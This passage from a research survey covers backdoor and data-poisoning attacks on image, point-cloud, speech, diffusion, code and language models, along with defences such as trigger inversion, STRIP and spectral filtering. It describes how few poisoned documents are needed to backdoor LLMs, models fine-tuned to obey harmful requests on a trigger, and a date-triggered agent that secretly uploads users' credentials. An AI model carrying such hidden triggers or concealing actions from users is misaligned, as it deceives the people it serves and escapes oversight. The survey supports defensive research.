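An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, calculates the strength of each wave. In photographs, the strength falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

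Many triggers disturb this pattern. The sharp edges of a pasted square contain strong high frequencies, and blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) trained a detector on the spectra of clean images and of images with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. The detector caught 98.5% of images with triggers it had not been trained on. Its accuracy figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs.

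An attacker can also deliberately put the trigger in an image's frequency spectrum. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FTrojan, which changes chosen middle and high frequencies in the image's colour channels. Each change spreads thinly over the whole picture, so people can hardly see it. On average, the ASR was 98.78% and clean accuracy fell by 0.56 percentage points.

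A network can learn such a faint signal because photographs contain little that resembles it. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a simple model of photographs to derive the pattern that stands out most at a given strength. In this model, a pattern stands out more when the following sum is larger:

Σ (δᵢ − δⱼ)², taken over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

Here δᵢ is the change to pixel i. The sum is largest when the pattern alternates between lighter and darker at every pixel, like a chessboard.

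The experiments support this account. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, all correctly labelled, the fine chessboard had an ASR of 95.7% on a ResNet-18. At the same strength, a chessboard of 2 × 2 pixel blocks reached 33.9% and random noise 0.6%. Models trained on clean data assigned the target label to at most 5.2% of images with the chessboard, so the poisoning accounts for nearly all of the effect.

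### What filtering removes

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a row, a pattern that alternates at every pixel (+1, −1, +1, −1) disappears, because ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. If the sign changes only every two pixels (+1, +1, −1, −1), half of the pattern's strength remains.

In the *Checkerboard* tests, a weak blur left the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 at 96%, while stronger blurs cut it to nearly zero. With coarser blocks, the rate under the stronger blurs was 51% to 71%. But that version also used 100 poisoned images instead of 20, so the coarser pattern may explain only part of the improvement.

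Compression has a similar effect, because it discards fine detail first. *LADDER* (2024) compared eleven attacks, including pasted squares, warps and frequency changes, on five image datasets at a 5% poisoning rate, and every ASR was between 92% and 100%. Attacks differed much more after lossy compression. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) measured an ASR of 12.5% for FTrojan, close to chance with ten classes, and 77.6% for WaNet's warp.

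Low frequencies survive compression better, but photographs are already full of them, so a smooth trigger stands out less. When Zeng and colleagues smoothed ordinary triggers and poisoned 10% of the data, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%. A smooth trigger optimised on a trained model reached an ASR of 97.3%, with clean accuracy at 84.5%.

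Training on compressed images may also change the result. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), JPEG compression cut the ASR of a frequency trigger to almost 0%, but the ASR stayed above 80% when the model had trained on compressed images, even at a compression level that lowered clean accuracy by 10%. FTrojan failed in the later study even though its training images were also compressed. The two studies used different triggers and types of compression, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

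Researchers have also used frequency triggers against models that output images. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) applies them to neural networks that compress images. Most preprocessing weakened the attacks there too, but reducing the number of colour levels did not.

### Graph spectra of point clouds

Linking each point of a point cloud to its nearest neighbours turns the cloud into a graph with frequencies of its own. The calculation uses the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 for each pair of linked points and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists how many links each point has. For any set of values v on the points,

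vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², taken over all linked pairs

The chessboard maximises this same sum on a pixel grid. The eigenvectors of L serve as the graph's waves, and those with larger eigenvalues change more sharply between neighbours.

For three points in a row, the waves are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. If the numbers in each wave move the points sideways, (1, 1, 1) shifts the whole row, (1, 0, −1) tilts it, and (1, −2, 1) pushes the middle point away from its neighbours. The discrete cosine transform uses the same three waves for a row of three pixels, so the graph version extends the image version directly.

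*Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with IBAPC, an attack whose trigger changes the spectrum of the whole object. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPBA, which changes only small neighbourhoods where the surface is already uneven, because people notice changes there less. In both attacks, the attacker controls training and optimises the trigger together with the model.

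Feng and colleagues compared five attacks on PointNet++ trained on ModelNet40 with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives each attack's ASR under routine augmentation and preprocessing.

| Applied | Ball | Rotation | IRBA's bend | IBAPC | SPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 98.9% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| random rotation, one axis | 99.0% | 7.7% | 97.7% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| random jitter | 98.7% | 95.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
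| outlier removal | 46.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 95.1% | 97.4% |

The two spectral triggers survived everything in the table, whereas FTrojan failed under ordinary compression, probably because routine point cloud cleaning does not target high frequencies. Outlier removal, for example, does not remove small shifts. Smoothing the surface is the closest equivalent to blurring an image, but Feng and colleagues did not test it.

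### Does the new input have a counterpart?

Four conditions could explain why some trigger ideas carry over and others fail. The most basic is that the new type of input has a counterpart to the original trigger. In point clouds, the counterpart to a square pasted onto an image is the cluster of added points that Xiang and colleagues used. Source code has no direct counterpart to a faint change in pixel values.

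AFRAIDOOR partly gets around this obstacle by making its numerical changes inside a surrogate model instead of in the code. A trigger that has a counterpart in the new setting may still fail. Point-cloud autoencoders accept the same bent objects as classifiers, but Yang and colleagues found that the original shape often leaked into the output.

### Does the trigger survive preprocessing?

SPBA kept its attack success rate above 97% under both rotation and outlier removal. Random rotation defeated the tilt trigger, and a 16 kHz sampling rate removed the ultrasonic tone. These results are consistent with the requirement that a trigger survive preprocessing and augmentation.

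However, preprocessing can also create a trigger. In *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), removing high frequencies from the input is the trigger. A defender who blurs every input to erase other triggers could activate this one. At first, filters of similar strength also set off the backdoor, so the attack includes a mode that restricts it to one strength.

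Compression is also unreliable as a defence if the attacker controls how the poisoned files are compressed. Li and colleagues used this control to raise FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%. They also designed a trigger that compression itself produces, and its ASR was at least 99.9% on three datasets.

### Can the architecture learn the trigger?

The fine chessboard is a good test of whether a trigger carries over, because the trigger and the poisoned images stayed the same while the architecture changed. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was between 89% and 99% on four convolutional networks, but only 50.2% on CCT, a compact transformer, and 35.8% on ViT-Small. With 100 poisoned images, it rose to 76.1% on CCT and 53.6% on ViT-Small.

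The architecture may not be the main cause, though. All six models started from random weights, and the two transformers also classified clean images less accurately. When the team fine-tuned pretrained models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was 79.2% on Swin-T (another transformer) and 82.1% on ResNet-50. This suggests that pretraining can remove much of the gap, although the experiment also used a stronger trigger and more poisoned images.

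Attack success rates can also differ widely between two convolutional networks. After compression, WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 77.6% on ResNet-18 but 16.7% on MobileNetV2, a smaller network. On celebrity faces, the rates were 79.0% and 77.4%, so the difference also depends on the dataset.

SRBA's intensity trigger, which never reaches a classifier that takes only coordinates, is a clearer case of a limit set by the model.

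### Can the attacker present it without spoiling the input?

A trigger that replaces a Latin "o" with a Cyrillic one goes unnoticed in an image model's prompt but can break a program. A trigger for code models can instead rewrite the code in an equivalent form, which keeps the program working.

Keeping the input intact matters less when nobody will run or inspect it. Schuster and colleagues' poisoned files did not have to work, and a cargo bag on a car's roof hid the car from a detector although people could easily see the bag. Spoiling the input makes discovery more likely but does not prevent a model from learning the trigger.

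Frequency-based triggers are also difficult to use on physical objects. Wang and colleagues suggest pasting a nearly transparent film carrying the trigger onto a real object. The camera would then have to record fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which blur and compression tend to remove.

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The ASR of a single attack can range from almost nothing to almost 100%, so an attack that is outperformed at a very low poisoning rate does not necessarily fail in general. In the *Checkerboard* experiments, the clean-label attack Narcissus had an ASR of 0.5% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.04%. Lu and colleagues measured an ASR of 98.8% when 5% of the training images carried the Narcissus trigger.

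Small differences in a defence also matter. Random rotation of up to 10° left the tilt trigger's ASR at 97.5% in Gao and colleagues' experiment but cut it to 7.7% in Feng and colleagues' experiment. The direction of rotation may explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues turned objects in only one direction. If Feng and colleagues turned them both ways, clean examples would lie between −10° and 10° and poisoned ones between 0° and 20°, so half of the poisoned examples would fall within the clean range.

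After outlier removal, the ball trigger had an attack success rate of 46.5% in Feng and colleagues' test and 0.03% in Ning and colleagues'. Feng and colleagues filtered only the test inputs of a model that had already learned the ball, whereas Ning and colleagues filtered the training data. The two tests also used different datasets, classifiers and filter settings.

Even people's ratings of the same trigger vary between studies. IRBA's bend scored at most 2.4 out of 5 for looking modified in Gao and colleagues' study, but 4.05 in a later study by Feng and colleagues. That study's participants saw a clean version of each object beside the altered ones, which probably made the bend easier to notice.

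Comparisons between domains are harder still, because an ASR and the distances reported for autoencoders have no common scale.

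## What each attack assumes about the attacker

Two attacks with the same success rate can pose very different threats, because one may require control of the whole training process and the other control of only a few hundred files in someone else's dataset. The table lists what the attacker controls and knows in one attack from each setting.

| Setting and attack | Controls examples | Controls labels or captions | Controls training and weights | Knows about the victim's model | Who presents the trigger |
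|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (BadNets) | yes | yes | yes | everything | attacker |
| Vision transformers (Megatron) | some | no | no | nothing, trains a surrogate | attacker |
| Point clouds (PCBA) | some | yes, for own examples | no | nothing, trains a surrogate | attacker, or someone carrying the object |
| LiDAR detectors (Mirage) | some | no | no | nothing, trains a surrogate | attacker, by mounting an object |
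| Speech (ultrasonic tone) | some | yes, for own examples | no | nothing | attacker, by playing a sound |
| Diffusion models (BadDiffusion) | yes | none exist | yes | everything | whoever supplies the noise or the damaged image |
| Text-to-image models (BadT2I) | yes | yes | yes | everything | user, by typing or pasting a prompt |
| Code completion (data contributor) | some | none exist | no | features of the chosen project | programmer, by opening a file |

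An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model may still need to know a lot about its training data. In PCBA, Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect objects similar enough to the victim's training data to train a useful surrogate model. The clean-label attack in *PointBA* requires access to the training data itself and to a clean model trained on it.

### Who presents the trigger

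In most LiDAR and speech attacks, someone must mount an object on a particular car or play a sound near a particular microphone each time they want to trigger the backdoor. This limits the number of victims and creates a risk of witnesses, but lets the attacker choose the time and the target.

With text-to-image and code models, the victim can supply the trigger. A user may paste a prompt that contains a hidden character, and a programmer may open a file that already has the features the backdoor responds to. The attacker can then reach many people without being near any of them, but loses control over when the backdoor activates.

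The outcome depends on how often the trigger appears. If a trigger phrase appears in one prompt in 10,000, a million prompts would activate the backdoor about 100 times, but a tester who tried 1,000 typical prompts would have only about a 10% chance of activating it.

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker "active" if they have to insert the trigger into the prompt and "passive" if they cannot. Its attack on code completion, where the programmer writes the input, uses the formatting of the existing code as the trigger. Many projects require contributors to follow a standard style, which software applies automatically. In the paper's sample of popular Python projects, 68% enforced one.

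The attacker fine-tunes a model in two rounds and then publishes it. The model first learns to continue code in the style of the prompt, and then to write insecure code when that style matches the trigger. One model with 32 billion parameters wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 95% of triggered cases, while the model's scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

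Tran and colleagues present earlier attacks on code models as requiring an active attacker, but Schuster and colleagues' autocomplete attack already relied on features of the programmer's own files. Using a popular formatting style as the trigger would also affect many programmers the attacker had no interest in, and any of them might notice the flaws.

In some attacks, nobody has to present the trigger. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes an agent, a language model that can run commands on its user's computer. The trigger is the date, which the surrounding software gives the model. Once the date reaches a chosen year, the agent does what the user asked but also uploads the user's credentials.

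The attack success rate was at least 99.6%, and when the model always picked its most likely next word, none of its replies mentioned the upload. Testing such an agent before the chosen year will not activate the backdoor unless the tester changes the date.

Physical triggers can also appear without the attacker if they are common enough. If the trigger is a cargo bag on a car's roof, for example, many cars already carry one. Li and colleagues describe a backdoored model that classifies a slightly tilted car as a plant, so a car parked on a slope might activate the backdoor. The voice backdoor in speech models activates whenever the chosen person speaks. Who presents the trigger therefore depends on how common it is as well as on the kind of model.

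### Why diffusion attackers publish models and point-cloud attackers contribute data

A point-cloud classifier learns from labelled objects, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by contributing chairs with an added cluster of points and the label "toilet". Ordinary training then teaches the classifier to associate the cluster (the trigger) with the label (the target output). A simple diffusion model trains without labels, and someone who only contributes data has no access to the noise used in training. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion therefore change the training objective, which requires control of the training.

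Pan and colleagues reviewed five earlier attacks on diffusion models, including two on text-to-image models, and found that all five changed the training objective as well as the data. They also listed BadDiffusion as changing the sampling process, although that attack, by Chou and colleagues, keeps the original sampler and changes only the noise it starts from.

Pan and colleagues' attack, BiBadDiff, changes only the training data, so a data contributor can do some damage to a diffusion model. However, ordinary requests for the target class produce the wrong pictures, so the attacker has no separate signal to switch the behaviour on and off.

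The two fields also differ in how people usually obtain a model. Training a large diffusion model is expensive, so many users start from a published one. In Chou and colleagues' scenario, the victim downloads a model, measures the quality of its images and accepts it if the score is at least as good as the publisher claimed. They point to Waifu Diffusion, a third party's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, as a sign that people use such models. Truong and Le add that a backdoor could also come from an insider or from an outside company that fine-tunes models for customers.

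Researchers who work on point clouds usually train their classifiers from scratch, according to Li and colleagues. They therefore need data more than a finished model. Xiang and colleagues argue that when a trainer collects data from as many sources as possible, one of those sources may be an attacker.

These assumptions reflect research habits rather than fixed properties of the inputs. The two spectral attacks on point clouds, IBAPC and SPBA, assume the attacker controls training, and the backdoor attack on a point-cloud autoencoder assumes the attacker publishes the model.

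### How realistic are the poisoning rates?

A high poisoning rate is an obstacle mainly for a data contributor, who has to get every poisoned example into somebody else's dataset. At a given rate, a larger dataset requires more poisoned examples. Poisoning 5% of ModelNet40's standard training set of 9,843 objects takes about 490 objects, which one contributor could plausibly supply, but poisoning 5% of 3 million captioned images would take 150,000.

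In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) estimated that an attacker using the poisoning rates of earlier attacks on image classifiers would have to change a million of the images used to train CLIP, which they considered unrealistic.

Changing labels may be harder than adding examples. Parsons and Li argue that self-driving car companies either annotate their own scans or review the labels they get from others, so an attacker can't easily edit the bounding boxes. If so, poisoning 15% of the scans with altered boxes, as in the main MOBA experiments, is much less realistic than placing an object where a data-collection vehicle will pass.

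The poisoning rate also doesn't reliably predict how well an attack will work. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the rate at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. Some attacks became more successful and others became less so.

In *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), a 1% poisoning rate gave an ASR of 64% on one version of Stable Diffusion and 98% on another, with the same set of celebrity faces. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% on the second version lowered the ASR to 74%. More poison should not weaken an attack that much, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the variation.

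### Counting poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, counting repeated runs. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models were given proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

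The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. By the end of training, the trigger raised it by over 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a tiny share of the training text:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
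- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The share fell more than 20-fold, while the effect stayed about the same. If the attack had required 1% of the largest training set, the attacker would have needed 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate.

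The figure of 250 is an approximate threshold, because the team tested nothing between 100 and 250 when training from scratch. They also leave open whether behaviour more complex than producing gibberish needs more data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the safety training that usually follows.

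Pallakonda and colleagues studied a more complex behaviour. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as learned if the ASR reached 90%. No model learned it from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more. The poisoned share of the data did not predict which models would learn it.

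Near the threshold, results varied greatly by chance. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the final training errors were almost identical.

The ratio of poisoned to clean data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. The model apparently learns from the clean examples when not to run the extra command.

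The agent needed about four times as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues' models. A more complex target output could explain this, but the two studies also used different models, stages of training and measures of success.

### Why the numbers may not apply to images or point clouds

Counts of poisoned documents and poisoned images can't be compared directly. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained between 400 and 900 tokens of gibberish, and a language model learns from every token it has to predict, while a poisoned image gives a classifier only one label. But image models usually train on each image many times (30 in Carlini and Terzis's experiments), whereas language models normally train on most of their initial training text only once or a few times.

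The number of poisoned images an attacker needs also depends on the trigger, even on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, twenty were enough for the fine chessboard pattern but not for Narcissus.

Carlini and Terzis came closest to repeating the test for images. They pasted a small square on captioned web images and trained CLIP-style models. With 300 poisoned images among 3 million (0.01%), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time.

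They then varied the amount of clean data and measured how similar the model's representations of different triggered images became. With 300 poisoned images, the effect was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images. With 75, it persisted in datasets of up to about a million images but weakened at 2 and 3 million. For images too, the number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, but only once there are enough of them.

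The result also depended on model size. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. A count measured on one image model may therefore be wrong for another.

A test for point clouds would have to keep the number of poisoned objects fixed while adding clean ones. ModelNet40's training set has fewer than 10,000 objects, which is too few to show what would happen with large collections of street scans.

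### Owners who plant backdoors

A model's owner can also plant a backdoor to protect the model from theft. The owner controls the data, training and weights, and presents the trigger personally, so they don't face an attacker's usual obstacles. But a thief may try to find, block or remove the backdoor.

To prove ownership of a model, the owner sends triggered inputs to a suspected copy and checks for a secret response. If an unrelated model gave that response to 1% of such inputs, five matches in a row would happen by chance about once in 10 billion tries, assuming the inputs are independent. A thief could plant a second backdoor and make the same claim, so the owner would also need evidence that their own backdoor was planted first.

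*Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to models that write or summarise code. Its method, CodeGuard, uses attention weights to find the most influential name or word in a training example, then swaps one of its letters for a look-alike character. Different examples get different look-alike characters, and the owner checks a suspected copy by putting all of them in one input.

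CodeGuard's verification rate reached 100% on both tasks. An earlier method that rewrites code in an equivalent form fell to 50% on summarisation, and it is hard to use when the input is a request in ordinary language. CodeGuard's look-alike character can break a program, but this matters less for the check because nobody has to run the input. The method's weak point is that a thief could block the check by converting unusual characters to ordinary letters before the model receives them.

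*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a backdoor to prevent unauthorised use of a diffusion model, rather than to prove it afterwards. It covers models that turn one image into another, for example by sharpening or repairing it. The model works normally when the input contains the owner's signature, a faint added pattern, and generates a warning image when it does not, which reverses the usual effect of a backdoor trigger.

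A fixed signature offers little protection against a thief who has the weights, because the thief can start with an arbitrary pattern and adjust it until the model produces good images. Qin and colleagues argue mathematically that this search recovers a working substitute for the signature, and their experiments confirm the risk.

A second network, which the owner keeps private, is trained to create a different signature for each image, so a signature stolen from one image does not work on another. However, legitimate users must depend on the owner for every image they process. The protection would also fail if a thief could easily retrain the model to work without signatures.

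## General-purpose defences outside image classification

Someone checking another person's model for a backdoor usually does not know the trigger. Several defences for image classifiers work without this knowledge. These defences rely on broader assumptions about how backdoors behave than PatchDrop, which depends on patches, or outlier removal, which depends on points in space. Researchers have therefore tried them on other kinds of model.

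### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model alone. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version, takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that sends images of other classes to that label. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, illustrate it with a classifier for cats and dogs. Leaving out the part that keeps the change small, the search for "cat" is

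τ_cat = the τ that minimises Σ ℓ(cat, f(x + τ)), summed over clean dog images x

Here f(x + τ) is the classifier's output for the altered image, and ℓ is its error if the right answer were "cat".

Suppose a classifier has ten labels. The search has to change only nine pixels to produce "bird", but 60 to 100 to produce any other label. A planted 3 × 3 square would explain the difference, so the defence flags "bird". This assumes that a trigger produces its label with a much smaller change to the image than anything learned in ordinary training. The defence did not detect WaNet, whose trigger is a warp of the image.

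Neural Cleanse also needs labels, clean examples and a suitable way to change those examples. Diffusion models have no labels, and although point clouds do, a trigger in a point cloud may add new points instead of changing existing values.

### Searching for one added point

Xiang, Miller and colleagues, who designed PCBA, also built a defence against it. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), they assume that the defender has the trained classifier and ten clean objects per class, but no training data.

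A search for a trigger over pixels stays within a fixed range of values, whereas an added point can go anywhere in space. Point-cloud classifiers are also fairly robust. For many pairs of classes, no point added near the objects of one class will make the classifier label most of them as the other, so a search for each pair would often find nothing.

For each source class, Xiang and colleagues search for the location closest to the class's objects at which adding one point makes the classifier mislabel at least 90% of them, whatever the wrong label is. The most common wrong label becomes the suspected target. With 40 classes, this takes 40 searches, compared with 1,560 for every ordered pair of source and target classes. One point is enough because PCBA depends mainly on the cluster's location, not its shape.

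Clean classifiers can have such locations too, mostly between similar classes. These natural locations tend to lie close to objects of the target class as well, and the best location often varies from one object to the next. The defence combines these signs in one number for each source class:

r = w · d_target / d_source

The two distances are from the location to objects of the target and source classes, and w measures how well the locations found for individual objects agree with the common one. A planted trigger should give an unusually large r. The defence uses the values for the other classes to estimate the probability of the largest r, and flags the classifier if that probability is below 5%.

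The defence caught eight of nine backdoored classifiers, identified the right target each time, and flagged none of nine clean ones. It narrowly missed the ninth backdoored classifier, at a probability of 5.4%. Using only the distance to the source objects would have caught seven and wrongly flagged four clean classifiers. Nine clean classifiers are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a true rate of 5% would flag none of them about 63% of the time.

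All nine attacks used PCBA's trigger, an added cluster of points. The search depends on a point in the right place activating the backdoor, so it is poorly suited to triggers that consist of a tilt, a bend or a shift in intensity.

### Elijah: inversion without labels

In BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, the network has to carry the trigger's shift in the noise from one generation step to the next. An and colleagues search for a pattern τ that behaves this way at the first step:

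minimise ‖average of M(ε + τ) − λτ‖

M is the network's prediction, ε is fresh noise, and λ is the share of the pattern that should reappear in the prediction. The team set λ to 0.5. The search requires no labels or images.

Elijah then adds τ to fresh noise and generates 16 images. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same clear image each time, while a clean model tends to produce poor images from such unfamiliar noise. A small classifier uses how much the images differ from one another and how noisy they are to predict whether the model is backdoored.

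The team used 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. The detector's accuracy was between 98% and 100%, even though its training examples never included the attack under test. The reconstructed trigger usually differed from the real one but was close enough to reveal the backdoor.

Elijah can also repair the model by retraining it to respond to noise containing τ as it does to noise without τ. This retraining alone disabled the original trigger within 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. Adding ordinary diffusion training fixed this, and clean images generated by the model worked as well as real ones for that training. The attack success rate fell by 96% to 100%, while FID rose by 3% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the clean data left the backdoor almost intact.

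### TERD: cancelling the unknown part

In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) object to two of Elijah's assumptions. They argue that the right value of λ depends on the attack. They calculate that it is close to 1 for BadDiffusion at the start of generation and 0 for TrojDiff, so Elijah's value of 0.5 is a compromise. Elijah also assumes that the images a backdoor produces look alike, which would not hold when TrojDiff targets a whole class of varied pictures.

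TERD avoids guessing λ by comparing two predictions. Suppose the trigger adds an unknown 0.3 to the network's prediction for one pixel. If the true noise is 0.8, the network predicts 1.1, and if it is −0.5, the network predicts −0.2. The error is 0.3 both times, so subtracting one error from the other gives zero whatever the unknown amount was. The search therefore minimises

‖(F(x₁) − ε₁) − (F(x₂) − ε₂)‖ − μ‖r‖

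where x₁ and x₂ contain the same candidate trigger r but different noise, ε₁ and ε₂, and F is the network's prediction. The last term rewards a larger trigger, because an empty one would otherwise be a perfect answer.

The noisy inputs should also contain the attacker's target image, which the defender doesn't have. TERD first uses random noise in its place, since almost nothing of the target remains at the noisiest steps. It then refines its estimate of the trigger using images that the model generates from that estimate.

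TERD checks a model for a backdoor by examining the trigger rather than the generated images. It measures how far the trigger moves each pixel's noise from the normal distribution, which is r²/2 for a shift of r at full noise strength. A high average across pixels suggests a trigger that covers the whole image, and a high variance suggests a small pasted one. TERD can also check a single noise input by comparing how probable it is with and without the trigger.

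Both checks were right in every case in the main tests, which used CIFAR-10 and two face datasets. Reconstructing a trigger on CIFAR-10 took 11 to 24 minutes, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train the model. Mo and colleagues also retested Elijah and got much worse results than An and colleagues had reported.

| Attack | Elijah's accuracy, original tests | Elijah retested: clean models cleared | Elijah retested: backdoored models caught |
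|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 51.7% |
| TrojDiff | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 3% | 62.3% |

In the TrojDiff retest, Elijah flagged every model as backdoored, including the clean ones. The gap between this result and its earlier near-perfect accuracy may come partly from the detector's training examples. Mo and colleagues appear to have used a single version of BadDiffusion, while An and colleagues used all their models from other attacks. The retest still shows that Elijah's accuracy depends on the set-up.

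TERD did worse on very faint triggers. Mo and colleagues consider this a minor problem because those backdoors also visibly damaged clean images. But TooBad's faint trigger damages them less, so the damage may not always reveal the backdoor.

Both defences assume that the trigger is in the noise, so they miss triggers in prompts, which T2IShield looks for.

### STRIP: does the prediction survive mixing?

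STRIP checks individual inputs. It blends a suspicious image with several clean ones and measures the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one label and 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. A pasted square often survives the blending and keeps producing the target label, so STRIP flags inputs whose entropy stays unusually low. It assumes the trigger survives blending better than the rest of the input.

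This is why STRIP caught the ball trigger but missed SRBA in Ning and colleagues' point-cloud tests. The same division appears in audio. Wang and colleagues tested STRIP and two other image defences alongside STEP on a speaker-identification model. The scores again show how often a triggered recording ranked above a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Audio trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo |
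|---|---|---|---|
| Audible tone | 99.97% | 50% | 9% |
| Everyday sound | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 50% | 85% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | 91.6% | 50% | 16% |
| Audio effects | 88.4% | 50% | 21% |
| Emotional voice | 76.6% | 50% | 13% |
| Room echo | 76.2% | 50% | 5% |

With the threshold set to balance missed triggers against false alarms, STRIP's error rate was below 1% for the three triggers that were purely added sounds but about 30% for the emotional voice and the echo. STRIP mixes other speech into the recording, which disturbs a trigger that is a property of the whole recording more than one that is a separate sound.

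SCALE-UP multiplies the input's values and checks whether the label stays the same. Its assumption fails on the audio model because the model's routine loudness adjustment cancels the multiplication, not because the input is audio. On a speaker-verification system without that adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 98% against a tone-like trigger.

TeCo compares how well an input's predicted label withstands different kinds of corruption. It scored far below 50% on six of the seven attacks, meaning it rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its output would raise the score for the room echo to 95% but lower the score for the ultrasonic tone to 15%, and a defender does not know which attack to expect.

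Diffusion models don't output a class label that a defence could monitor, so UFID, which Wang and colleagues describe in *Backdoor Sentinel*, randomly perturbs the input and checks whether the generated images stay similar. This works better against backdoors that produce one fixed image than against those that produce varied images of a class or replace a single object. Each check also takes a lot of compute because it requires generating several images. STRIP has no direct equivalent for code because averaging two programs does not produce a program.

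### Outliers in a model's internal features

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned examples in the training set. Both record the model's internal features for each example. Activation clustering groups the examples by these features, on the assumption that the model relies on the trigger for poisoned examples and on content for clean ones. The spectral method finds the direction v in which the features vary most, then scores each example:

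score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

Here h is the example's features and h̄ is the average.

Suppose a class has 95 clean examples at one point and five poisoned ones a distance d away. The average lies 0.05d from the clean examples and 0.95d from the poisoned ones, so the poisoned ones score 361 times higher. But they add only about 0.05d² to the variance. If real examples vary in another direction with a standard deviation above roughly 0.22d, v will follow that direction instead. The method therefore assumes that the trigger affects the features more than ordinary differences do, such as whether a chair has arms.

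Ning and colleagues computed spectral scores for 3,000 clean and 500 poisoned objects from each of their datasets, and the scores did not separate SRBA's poisoned objects from the clean ones. According to Xiang and colleagues, filters of this kind also fail against PCBA's added cluster, although STRIP detects a similar ball-shaped trigger. PCBA's low poisoning rate could be one reason, since a few poisoned examples add little variance. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use these filters without its training data.

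### Pruning a diffusion model

Pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on a few neurons that the model doesn't need for normal behaviour. One version, adversarial neuron pruning, first perturbs the weights to expose these neurons. This step assumes that the right perturbation will make a backdoored classifier tend to predict the target label.

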